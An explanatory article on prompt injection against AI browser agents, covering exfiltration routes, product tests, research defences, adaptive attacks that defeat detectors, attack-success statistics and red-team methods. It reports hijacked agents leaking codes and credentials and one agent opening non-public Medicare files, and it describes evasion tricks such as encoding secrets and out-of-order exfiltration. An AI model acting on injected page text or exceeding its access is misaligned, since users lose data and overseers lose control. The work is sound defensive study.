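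The virtual machine does not protect the user's email account if the user has logged in to that account on the machine. Deleting the machine afterwards cannot take back a code that the agent has already sent. The developer must also block the machine from reaching other devices on the local network, such as a file server, and keep its software up to date to make it harder for malware to escape.

Each machine uses memory and takes time to start, and deleting it also deletes any logins and useful downloads. A user who wants to keep a file can move it to their own computer, but the risk moves with it. Exporting a plain-text or image copy reduces that risk, but doesn't work for a spreadsheet the user needs to edit.

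### Credentials that expire

Some tasks do need an account, such as finding a discount code that the shop has emailed to the user. Instead of opening the whole inbox to the agent, the email service could give it a credential that works for ten minutes and only lets it read messages from kettles.example. The agent could then find the discount but not the login code, and it could not send any mail. An attacker who stole the credential would have at most ten minutes to use it.

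Most of the protection here comes from the narrow scope. A short lifetime alone would not have stopped the Comet attack described earlier, because the agent read the code and posted it in the same session. Matching passwords to domains is similarly limited because it keeps the email password out of the shop's forms but does not protect an inbox that is already open.

This measure also depends on what the service supports. Many websites offer only an ordinary login, which lets the agent do nearly everything the user can. A long task may also outlast the credential. Asking the user to renew it interrupts them, while letting the harness renew it automatically removes much of the benefit.

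### Where the agent can send data

Once the agent has read the code, the harness can still try to keep it from leaving. The agent could send it in a message or a form, but it could also hide it in an address:

```
https://photos.invalid/kettle.png?ref=482913
https://482913.photos.invalid/kettle.png
```

Requesting the upper address puts the code in the attacker's server log, as in the OpenAI example described earlier. The lower address can leak the code before the browser contacts that server. The browser must first look up the host in the domain name system, the internet's directory of host names, and that query can reach a directory server the attacker runs. The harness therefore has to block the address before the lookup.

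The strictest rule is an allowlist for outgoing requests. If only kettles.example is on the list, both requests fail. But the agent could still post the code as a public reply to the review, much as Comet did on Reddit. To prevent that, the harness would also have to block the agent from submitting forms on the shop's site. This block wouldn't interfere with a task that only requires reading.

A strict list of allowed sites breaks many pages, because they load pictures, sign-in services or payment forms from other companies. A looser rule would let the agent open any address already recorded by a web crawler that has no access to the user's data. This would block an address containing the user's login code, because the crawler would not have recorded it. An attacker could get around the rule by publishing ten ordinary pages in advance, one for each digit, and having the agent open the page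 for each digit of a six-digit code in order. The harness could look for such odd sequences, but the attacker would already have part of the code by the time it detected one.

Software can also search outgoing data for known secrets. This helps against accidental leaks, but a misled agent can evade the search by writing a secret code backwards or spelling it out in words.

### Asking the user to confirm

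The harness can pause before the agent pays or discloses anything and ask the user. How well this works depends on what the prompt says. Before the agent posts the code on the shop's site, the user might see either of these:

```
vague:     The agent needs to verify your account. Continue?
specific:  Post "482913" from mail.example publicly on kettles.example?
```

A misled agent might write a vague approval prompt because it read in a review that the shop required verification. The harness should therefore build the prompt from the action itself, showing the exact data and its destination, or the terms of the payment. It should display the prompt outside the web page, where the page cannot cover or imitate it. A user who believes that shops need verification codes may still approve.

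Frequent prompts can also weaken security. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not reliably notice or act on warnings, and in which repeated requests for permission led to less secure behaviour. They did not measure how users of AI agents respond.

Iqbal's planning software proposed 3,466 steps for 1,091 harmless tasks, so asking the user to approve every step would mean about three prompts per task. Asking only about page elements that third parties had created or changed would interrupt about one task in ten, but it would allow a harmful action on the shop's own form.

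Confirmation also requires someone to be present. An agent that works overnight must either stop at the first payment or have permission in advance, which an attacker would hope to exploit.

### How an agent undoes the same-origin policy

Without an agent, the same-origin policy would stop a script in the poisoned review from reading the inbox, even with both tabs open. The agent gets around this because it sees both sites as the user does, and the browser treats whatever the agent copies from one to the other as ordinary typing. Keeping the sites separate then depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection.

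Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how far current products allow this. In late January and early February 2026, they built harmless test pages on two domains and asked each agent what it could see and do there. They tested Atlas both with and without its agent mode:

| Browser or agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types into a page when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
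| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to agent mode |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet were all open to cross-site attacks. Each could read content from another site within a page and also act on the page, so a successful prompt injection could make it carry data from one site to the other.

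The researchers demonstrated the data theft on Atlas in agent mode. The user asked the agent to summarize the attacker's page, which contained a frame from another site. An instruction on the page made the agent include the frame's content in the summary and enter the summary in a form that submitted itself. The attack also let a frame steal from the page around it. That version is more worrying because many sensitive sites refuse to load inside other sites' pages, while ordinary sites routinely carry advertisements in frames.

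The study leaves some doubt about how easily a page could start such an attack by itself, because in the general test of page instructions, the researchers told the agents to follow them. Atlas complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The researchers reply that they were not trying to develop sophisticated injections, and that a better attempt might succeed even if a simple one fails.

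In the kettle example, the email is in a separate tab instead of a frame. Copilot was the only agent that freely read other sites' tabs, but it could not type the code anywhere. The agents that could act might not need the tab to be open already, since they could open the inbox themselves.

Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode could read a password that the page showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, so a successful injection could do more damage. An agent's memory can cause harm even without an injection. An agent that once summarised a fake bank site might later give the user the scammer's phone number as the bank's.

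The University of Washington's news report on the study says Firefox AI Mode was the least risky product and the most limited. Microsoft, which makes Edge and Copilot, partly funded the research. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner's online summary, updated in April, only advises caution.

Wang and colleagues found that agentic browsers often violated the same-origin policy even without an attack. They added an enforcement tool called SOPGuard to the open-source browser BrowserOS, and report that the tool preserved the agent's usefulness and caused little delay.

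### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

In December 2025, Google described a design for Chrome that restricts which sites an agent can use and what it can do there. According to TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025), the site limits, called Agent Origin Sets, let the agent read some sites without acting on them, and both read and act on others. In the kettle example, kettles.example would be on the list and mail.example should not be, so the agent could not open the inbox whatever the review contained.

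If the user had asked for the kettle from last week's newsletter, the agent would need both sites, and the limit would no longer separate them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or whether a malicious page could influence that decision. When they tested Chrome's agent after Google's announcement, it still read a frame from another site. Google's rules may have treated the frame as relevant, or may not have covered that kind of request.

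A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action that the agent proposes. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about the action, which it compares with the user's goal. If the agent was looking for a kettle, the critic should reject a proposal to open the inbox. 9to5Google reports that the planning model has to revise its plan after a veto, and that control returns to the user after repeated failures.

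DeAction, the action guard described earlier, reads the screenshot, so an attacker can put instructions to it on the page. Google's critic does not see the page, which prevents this but also leaves it with less information. If the user asked the agent to buy the best-reviewed kettle and a poisoned review steered it to a bad one, "add kettle to basket" would still appear to match the request.

The harness also asks the user to approve purchases and access to banking and medical sites, according to *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features with Human Oversight Guardrails*. Google calls prompt injection an open challenge and says the layers are meant to make attacks difficult and costly, which is a weaker claim than saying they prevent attacks.

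Iqbal found a gap in any limit based on origin. When a site loads another company's script, the browser treats whatever the script writes into the page as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed, and 86% of the pages contained at least one. Chrome's site limit therefore lets through an advertisement added this way along with the shop's own content.

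### Hiding untrusted text from the agent

Three research designs from 2026 set limits within a page. On the web, an agent's next step usually depends on what the page contains, so the agent can rarely fix its whole plan before reading anything. CaMeL, an earlier Google DeepMind design that partly inspired Chrome's critic, uses such a fixed plan to avoid injections. The newer designs let the agent look at the page first and restrict what untrusted content can do.

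Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replace each untrusted part of a page with a labelled placeholder. When the agent needs information from one, it puts a question to a second, isolated model that reads the hidden text. The agent must also specify the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or one option from a short list. For the poisoned review, the exchange might be:

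```
the agent sees:  id: review:3
it asks:         Is this review positive, neutral or negative?
it receives:     positive
```

Even if the review completely takes over the second model, that model can return only one of the three words, so the instruction to open the inbox cannot reach the agent. This restriction guarantees that untrusted text cannot give the agent new instructions.

Querying each review separately limits the damage, because one poisoned review cannot change the answers about the others. It can still cause a false answer about itself. In an example from the paper, a user wants to add a person to a project called "dotfiles". The agent cannot see the project names, so it asks whether each one is "dotfiles" and acts on the first yes. If an attacker's project produces a false yes first, the agent adds the person to that project instead.

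The guarantee assumes that the site's owner is honest and that every untrusted element has the right label. Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 labelling rules per site were enough for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. If the owner supplies no labels, a language model can infer them from the page's code after software has removed the text. Any untrusted group of elements the model misses could expose the agent to an attacker. Nikolić and colleagues report that it missed about 7% of untrusted groups on Booking.com, 11% on GitLab and none on Reddit.

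The agent also cannot answer questions that call for free text, such as what a reviewer disliked about the lid. Nikolić and colleagues let the isolated model return a sentence if the user approves it first. This brings back the problem with approval prompts, since the user has to spot the attack.

Dividing work between models does not make a system safer unless code controls what passes between them. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested an attack in which a web page gets cooperating agents to keep handing a task back and forth. It had no effect on an agent working alone, but when agents worked in a group, it succeeded in an average of 80% of runs with three of the four models tested.

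### Disabling what the task does not need

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) lets the agent read untrusted text if the task requires it, but removes its ability to act outside the task. For every button, link and field, a language model decides whether the user's task needs it. The model receives only that element and the elements that contain it in the DOM. When it judges the shop's "Change password" button, for example, its input doesn't include the reviews, so the poisoned review cannot influence whether the button is enabled.

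A second process works down the DOM from the top and labels content by its source, such as the site's developer, its users or an advertiser. When it reaches a heading such as "Customer reviews", it marks everything below as untrusted before reading any of it, and nothing there can become more trusted later. The system then removes untrusted content that the task does not need and makes the rest read-only. If the two processes disagree, the stricter result applies, and ordinary code enforces it.

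In the kettle example, the task needs the reviews, so the agent reads the poisoned one. But the reply button beneath it should not work, and neither should the inbox controls, because the task does not involve email. The guarantee is that attacker text cannot influence an element's permissions unless that text lies on the path to the element. The exception is when it does lie on the path and no heading or other clue comes before it. Villa and Tan found this for 94 of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content (about 0.1%) in a sample of 5,664 pages. They used language models to label the sample, so the true figure could be higher.

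The design also assumes that the labelling models judge correctly when nobody is attacking them. It covers text but not screenshots, so it would not stop the image attacks described earlier. Its checks apply only to elements on a page, so if the agent can also open an address directly, the developer needs a separate limit on addresses to stop the agent from sending the login code as part of an address.

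### Deciding on one element at a time

In Iqbal's design, INTACT, software records which company's script created or changed each element as a page loads. A language model first picks out the part of the page that the task seems to need. It then goes through the elements in that part one at a time, deciding whether to click each one, type in it, select something or leave it alone. For each decision, the model receives the element, the user's request and a list of earlier actions, but no text from other elements.

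Ordinary code limits each decision to the element the model is reading, so the text of one element cannot cause an action on another. The poisoned review may lead the model to try to open the inbox, but the model can act only on the review, and a paragraph of text cannot be clicked. The code also requires the user's consent before any action on an element that a third party created or changed.

Iqbal assumes that the site is honest and trusts whatever the site's servers deliver. In the kettle example, the shop's servers deliver the reviews, so a link inside the poisoned review would count as the shop's own, and the agent could click it without asking. The click would not carry the login code, since the model has not seen the inbox, but it could take the agent to the attacker's page. INTACT also assumes that scripts on the page do not tamper with the recording software, and it does not cover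 attacks that span several pages.

The isolation makes some ordinary tasks impossible. The model cannot compare values in different elements, so it cannot tell which of two kettles has the better rating.

### What the tests of the three designs showed

| Design | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on harmless tasks | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content masking | 17% | 0%, or 6% with one wrong label | 4 of 41 types of GitLab task needed free text that the user had to approve | 1.05 to 1.84 times as much |
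| Prismata | 85.5% | 0.7% | Success fell from 29.9% to 26.6% | About 1.5 times as much |
| INTACT | 73.1% | 12.8%, all still subject to consent | 3.7% of tasks lost something they needed | About twice as much |

These percentages do not rank the designs, because the researchers used different attacks and counted different things as success.

Nikolić and colleagues tested masking with 12 attack goals on GitLab. The unprotected agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, resisted most of them, and a written warning reduced the attacks' success rate to 8%. No attacks succeeded with masking, but the test was too small for that to be strong evidence by itself. The design is a better argument for masking, because it leaves no route for an attacker's instruction as long as the labels are right. A single wrong label on the text containing the attack removed most of masking's advantage over the warning.

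Villa and Tan used pop-ups that tried to draw the agent to a malicious site, and counted a click as a success. Their tests show that Prismata can remove or disable a hostile pop-up, but none of these attacks tried to steal data from an inbox. In a different test, closer to the poisoned review, the unprotected agent followed the attack only once in 21 attempts, which left little for Prismata to improve. The fall in completed tasks amounts to about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise do, though it looks small in percentage points.

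Iqbal told the model to obey any injected instruction, so an ordinary agent would fail less often than the 73.1% in his test. Most of the attacks that got through INTACT's planner involved a "Continue" button the attacker had added to the page. When attackers asked for data from elsewhere on the page, the ordinary planner copied it in 345 of 546 cases and INTACT's planner in none. For those attacks, the user would be asked to approve a pointless click instead of a leak.

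INTACT's effect on harmless tasks is the least certain of the three because nobody carried out the plans. Instead, the language model that made the plans also judged whether they selected suitable elements, and it could not decide about a third of them. The 3.7% figure includes only tasks for which the ordinary plan was clearly adequate and INTACT's was not. The model rated 10% of INTACT's plans inadequate, compared with 5% of the ordinary ones. Planning with INTACT also took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running the decisions in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but he has not built that version.

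A developer could combine these ideas, for example by hiding reviews when the task does not need them and disabling the reply button when it does. None of the designs would stop a well-written fake review from persuading the agent that a bad kettle was good. Villa and Tan leave that problem to the model's judgement and to the sites that host the reviews.

### Harm that starts with the agent

An agent can also do harm on a genuine page that nobody has tampered with. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. Blocklists and phishing detectors check whether a page is dangerous to the agent, so they aren't designed to catch misbehavior by the agent itself.

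Limits on access still apply to a misled agent, because they do not depend on who caused the action. An agent without a login cannot use the user's account to open restricted files, and one with read-only access cannot change them. But these limits may not help if a site has left private files open to anyone who finds the address. The harness would then have to compare the agent's actions with the task and stop the agent if it starts looking for files the user did not ask for. The harness should also keep its own record of every address and action, since the agent's summary might leave them out.

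## Testing the protections together

To judge an agent's safety, a developer has to attack the complete agent, with the model, harness and settings that users will have, and record any resulting losses. Adding up the published results for each protection would not show how safe the agent is, because researchers tested the protections on different pages and with different agents, and two checks may miss the same pages.

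### A test that a small team can run

The team first lists what the agent could lose and plants a fake version of each item. For an agent that shops for kettles and can read the user's email, the list might be:

| What the user could lose | What the team plants | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| A password | A made-up password for a test account | Any server except that account's own receives it |
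| Private email | A message containing a unique code | The code appears in an outgoing request, a form or a public post |
| Money | A test card with a spending limit | The mock payment service records a charge that the user did not approve |
| Control of the computer | A harmless file on the attack page | The browser saves the file |

Each fake code should be unique so that ordinary software can search the records for it. A misled agent may disguise the code, so a person should also check every request to an unexpected address.

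The team should run the attacks on its own copies of websites and block the agent's machine from the rest of the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal impact, but a careless test could do more damage.

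The copies need to look real, because some models notice when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An agent may be more careful in a mock shop with three products and a placeholder name than in a real one.

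Each harmful page needs a harmless version, as in CredLeakBench. The two should have the same layout, task and amount of text, and differ only in the harmful part. For example, the harmless version of a fake sign-in button is an identical button that leads to the official address, and that of a poisoned review is a review of the same length with ordinary advice. The harmless pages measure false alarms and can expose a detector that reacts to the wrong feature, as SnapGuard did.

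The team then runs every pair several times with the protections on and several times with them off. The unprotected runs show whether the attacks work at all. If the agent ignores an attack without any protection, a low score with protection means little. The team needs four measurements:

```
harm rate         = harmful runs with a recorded loss / all harmful runs
false-alarm rate  = harmless runs stopped or interrupted / all harmless runs
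completion rate   = harmless tasks finished correctly / all harmless runs
added delay       = median time with protections − median time without
```

Suppose the agent runs three times on each page in 40 pairs, for 120 harmful and 120 harmless runs. With the protections off, it loses something in 48 harmful runs and completes 108 harmless tasks. With them on, it loses something in six harmful runs and completes 99 harmless tasks, and the protections interrupt 12 harmless runs. The protections cut the harm rate from 40% to 5%, but they also cut the completion rate from 90% to 82.5% and have a false-alarm rate of 10%. That would be a bad trade-off for an agent that rarely meets a harmful page, for the reasons given earlier.

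The evidence should come from the server logs, the network record and the browser's list of downloads. The agent's account is unreliable because an agent can open an attacker's page and still give the user a correct answer, as GPT-4o did in the AdInject tests.

If no attack succeeds on 60 different pages, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Testing one page 60 times gives weaker evidence because the runs are similar.

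Finally, the team lets people try to break the complete system. The testers should know how every protection works and be told which one stopped each failed attack. At least one tester should have had no part in building the protections. The team can set a limit in advance, such as 50 revisions for each kind of loss, and record how many attacks have succeeded after 1, 10 and 50 attempts. When the team fixes a weakness, the testers should also write new attacks, because the fix may block only the page that exposed the problem. The team should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model or the harness.

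### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

The last step takes the most work, but using a public collection of known attacks instead can give misleading results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

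The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first uses the model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would help the attack succeed. The second trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones. The third uses a language model to produce variations on the best attacks found so far. The fourth came from an online contest with more than 500 participants. All four repeat a cycle of trying attacks, scoring the results and revising the most promising ones.

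Two of the defences change only what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the automated search for better variations raised the rate above 95% for both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

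Separate detectors also did badly. The search got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Many successful attacks presented the harmful step as a routine requirement of the task, like the login pop-ups in LoginTrap. A detector could not flag such text without also flagging a lot of harmless text. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

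The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action again, the page must have caused it. The search defeated MELON in 76% of cases without using any information about how it worked. Using full details of the method, the search succeeded in 95% of cases, because the attack could then tell the model to behave differently in the second run.

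A fixed test makes a defence look stronger than it is, because the defence's developers usually know the same or similar attacks when they build it. The defence can then pass by recognising familiar wording. AdaptiveVPI showed the same weakness in defences that read screenshots.

These rates do not predict how often ordinary attackers succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and the search received each detector's confidence score, which a stranger posting a review would not see. Some of the defences were also meant to stop users from misusing a model, which is a different problem. But an attacker can often install the same commercial browser as the victim and practise on it in private, so a team should not assume that attackers will have only one attempt. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

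On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. A small team cannot recruit 500 people, but it can spend a few days attacking its own product and make it easy for outsiders to test. The paper also warns against using a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, because attacks can fool that model too, which is another reason to count real submissions and downloads.

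### Whether two checks miss the same pages

Suppose that one check misses 32% of harmful pages, as PhishVision did in its developer's test, and a second misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the second check misses the same share of the pages that got past the first as it does of any others. But every page that gets past the second check might also get past the first. For 1,000 harmful pages, the two cases give:

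```
independent errors:  0.32 × 0.20 = 0.064    64 pages pass both checks
complete overlap:    0.20                   200 pages pass both checks
```

In the second case, the first check adds nothing. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the two checks never miss the same page, to 20%. The two checks are unlikely to fail independently if they use similar information. For example, a phishing page on a hacked blog could pass checks of both the domain's age and its reputation.

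A team can measure how often both checks miss the same attack by running both on every test page, even when the first has already raised an alarm, and counting the pages that pass both. An attacker who can revise a page will look for a version that passes both, so a count from a fixed set of pages is likely to be too low.

False alarms also add up. If the two checks wrongly flag 1% and 2% of harmless pages, together they flag about 3% if their errors are independent. The added delay depends on whether the checks run one after the other or at the same time.

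### One attempt and a hundred attempts

An attacker who can make 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has the same 63% chance overall as the hundred hostile pages described earlier:

```
1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63%
```

The same calculation applies to an attacker who shows one page to 100 different users. With a 1% chance of success against each user, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one victim.

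Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan got through Opus 4.5's safeguards in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to this after ten attempts but far below it after 100, probably because some scenarios resisted almost every attack while others failed early.

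The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance the next time. A team should therefore measure the attacker's success rate after different numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for the first attempt. It should also be wary of any rate published without the number of attempts.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude

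Anthropic has published unusually detailed attack success rates for its browser agent. When it released Opus 4.5, it compared the safeguards from the first preview of its Claude for Chrome extension with improved ones. An automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | Without safeguards | With the preview's safeguards | With improved safeguards |
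|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards, which include software that scans untrusted content for injections, helped more than the choice of model. The preview's safeguards had helped little, especially for Opus 4.5.

The percentages are the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded. If 30 environments each faced 100 attacks, a 1.4% success rate would mean 42 successes out of 3,000. Those successes could all have occurred in one environment or been spread across all 30. The table therefore doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. Anthropic says that a 1% rate is still a meaningful risk.

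Anthropic reported the effect of repeated attempts for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. Good results in coding tests are therefore of little use to a developer of a web agent.

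Later models did better in some browser tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports one successful attack in 148 cases without safeguards, or 0.68%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 3.7%.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional testers attack the browser agent in 129 web environments kept out of the model's training. VentureBeat reports that the testers hijacked the agent in 31% of cases before safeguards took effect. The rate for the older Opus 4.5 was 8.0%, but that test used an automated attacker with a list of known techniques, so the two rates are not comparable and do not show that Opus 4.8 is easier to attack.

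Attacks then succeeded against Opus 5 in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. In a Gray Swan test that is not limited to browsers, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The browser result is a large improvement if the scenarios and attackers were the same as before. However, it is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 3% of such scenarios, and an attacker with a new technique could exceed that rate.

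Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 also resisted adaptive attackers about as well as Anthropic's leading models in coding and computer-use tests. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, and that most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Most of the Haiku tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products.

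Anthropic ran or commissioned most of these tests and has a commercial reason to make its models look good. But it published the unfavourable results too, including the 57.1% for Opus 4.6 with safeguards on.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

According to Fox News, OpenAI has used rewards to train a language model to search for attacks on its Atlas browser. The model tries an attack in a simulation that predicts how the browser's agent would reason and act, then revises the attack and tries again. OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before criminals do, because the model receives information about the agent's reasoning that outsiders lack.

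In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, it wrote a resignation message instead. After a security update, Atlas detected the injection and warned the user, according to Dataconomy. This shows that the method can find a serious attack and that OpenAI could block it. One example does not give a success rate, so nobody can compare it with Anthropic's figures.

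Attacks on Atlas continued after that update. Zenity Labs took control of Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet and Copilot in Edge at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, without the victim clicking anything. These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed.

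### LayerX's test of six tools

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published a test of five AI browsers and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Its researchers built a page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked each agent to solve it. Once the agent had learned to give wrong answers, the game's next step was to open another page and copy the contents of a text box.

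That page redirected to the user's work account on GitHub, where the researchers had placed login details in a plain text file. All six agents copied the details and passed them to the game. According to LayerX, agents stop applying their usual safety rules once a page convinces them they are in a game.

| Tool | Date of LayerX's report to the developer | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
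| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed without action |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |

LayerX did not say how many times it ran the test, so the failure of all six tools does not give a success rate for the attack. It also did not describe a control page that asked for the same file without the puzzle, which would have shown whether the puzzle made any difference. LayerX reported its findings to the developers five to eight months before publication, and the products may have changed in that time.

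The outcomes in the table are LayerX's own account. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, repeats them and adds that Infosecurity Magazine had contacted the companies for comment. LayerX has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells protection for AI browsers and has announced that the internet company Akamai is buying it.

The demonstration is still a useful model for a team's own test because it involves several protections. An address check would have allowed the redirect, since GitHub is a genuine site. A limit that kept the agent on the game's site would have stopped it. LayerX recommends asking the user before an agent reads data from a logged-in account, and this could also have worked if the confirmation prompt had named GitHub.

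Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* reports a simpler attack on Tabstack, a cloud-based web agent from Mozilla. Researchers asked the agent to summarise a page, but hidden instructions sent it to an attacker's form, where it entered the conversation history and submitted it. Brave competes with Mozilla, so it too has an interest in publicising the failure.

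### Whether developers can solve the problem

OpenAI does not expect to eliminate prompt injection. In December 2025, it compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which companies can reduce but never remove. Fox News reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that such attacks on generative AI may never be fully mitigated.

The test that found no successful attack on Opus 5 came seven months later and is the strongest evidence against that view. But as Nasr and colleagues point out, no experiment of this kind can prove that a defence is secure. The Black Hat demonstration included Claude in Chrome and took place after Opus 5's release, though Zenity may have used an earlier model.
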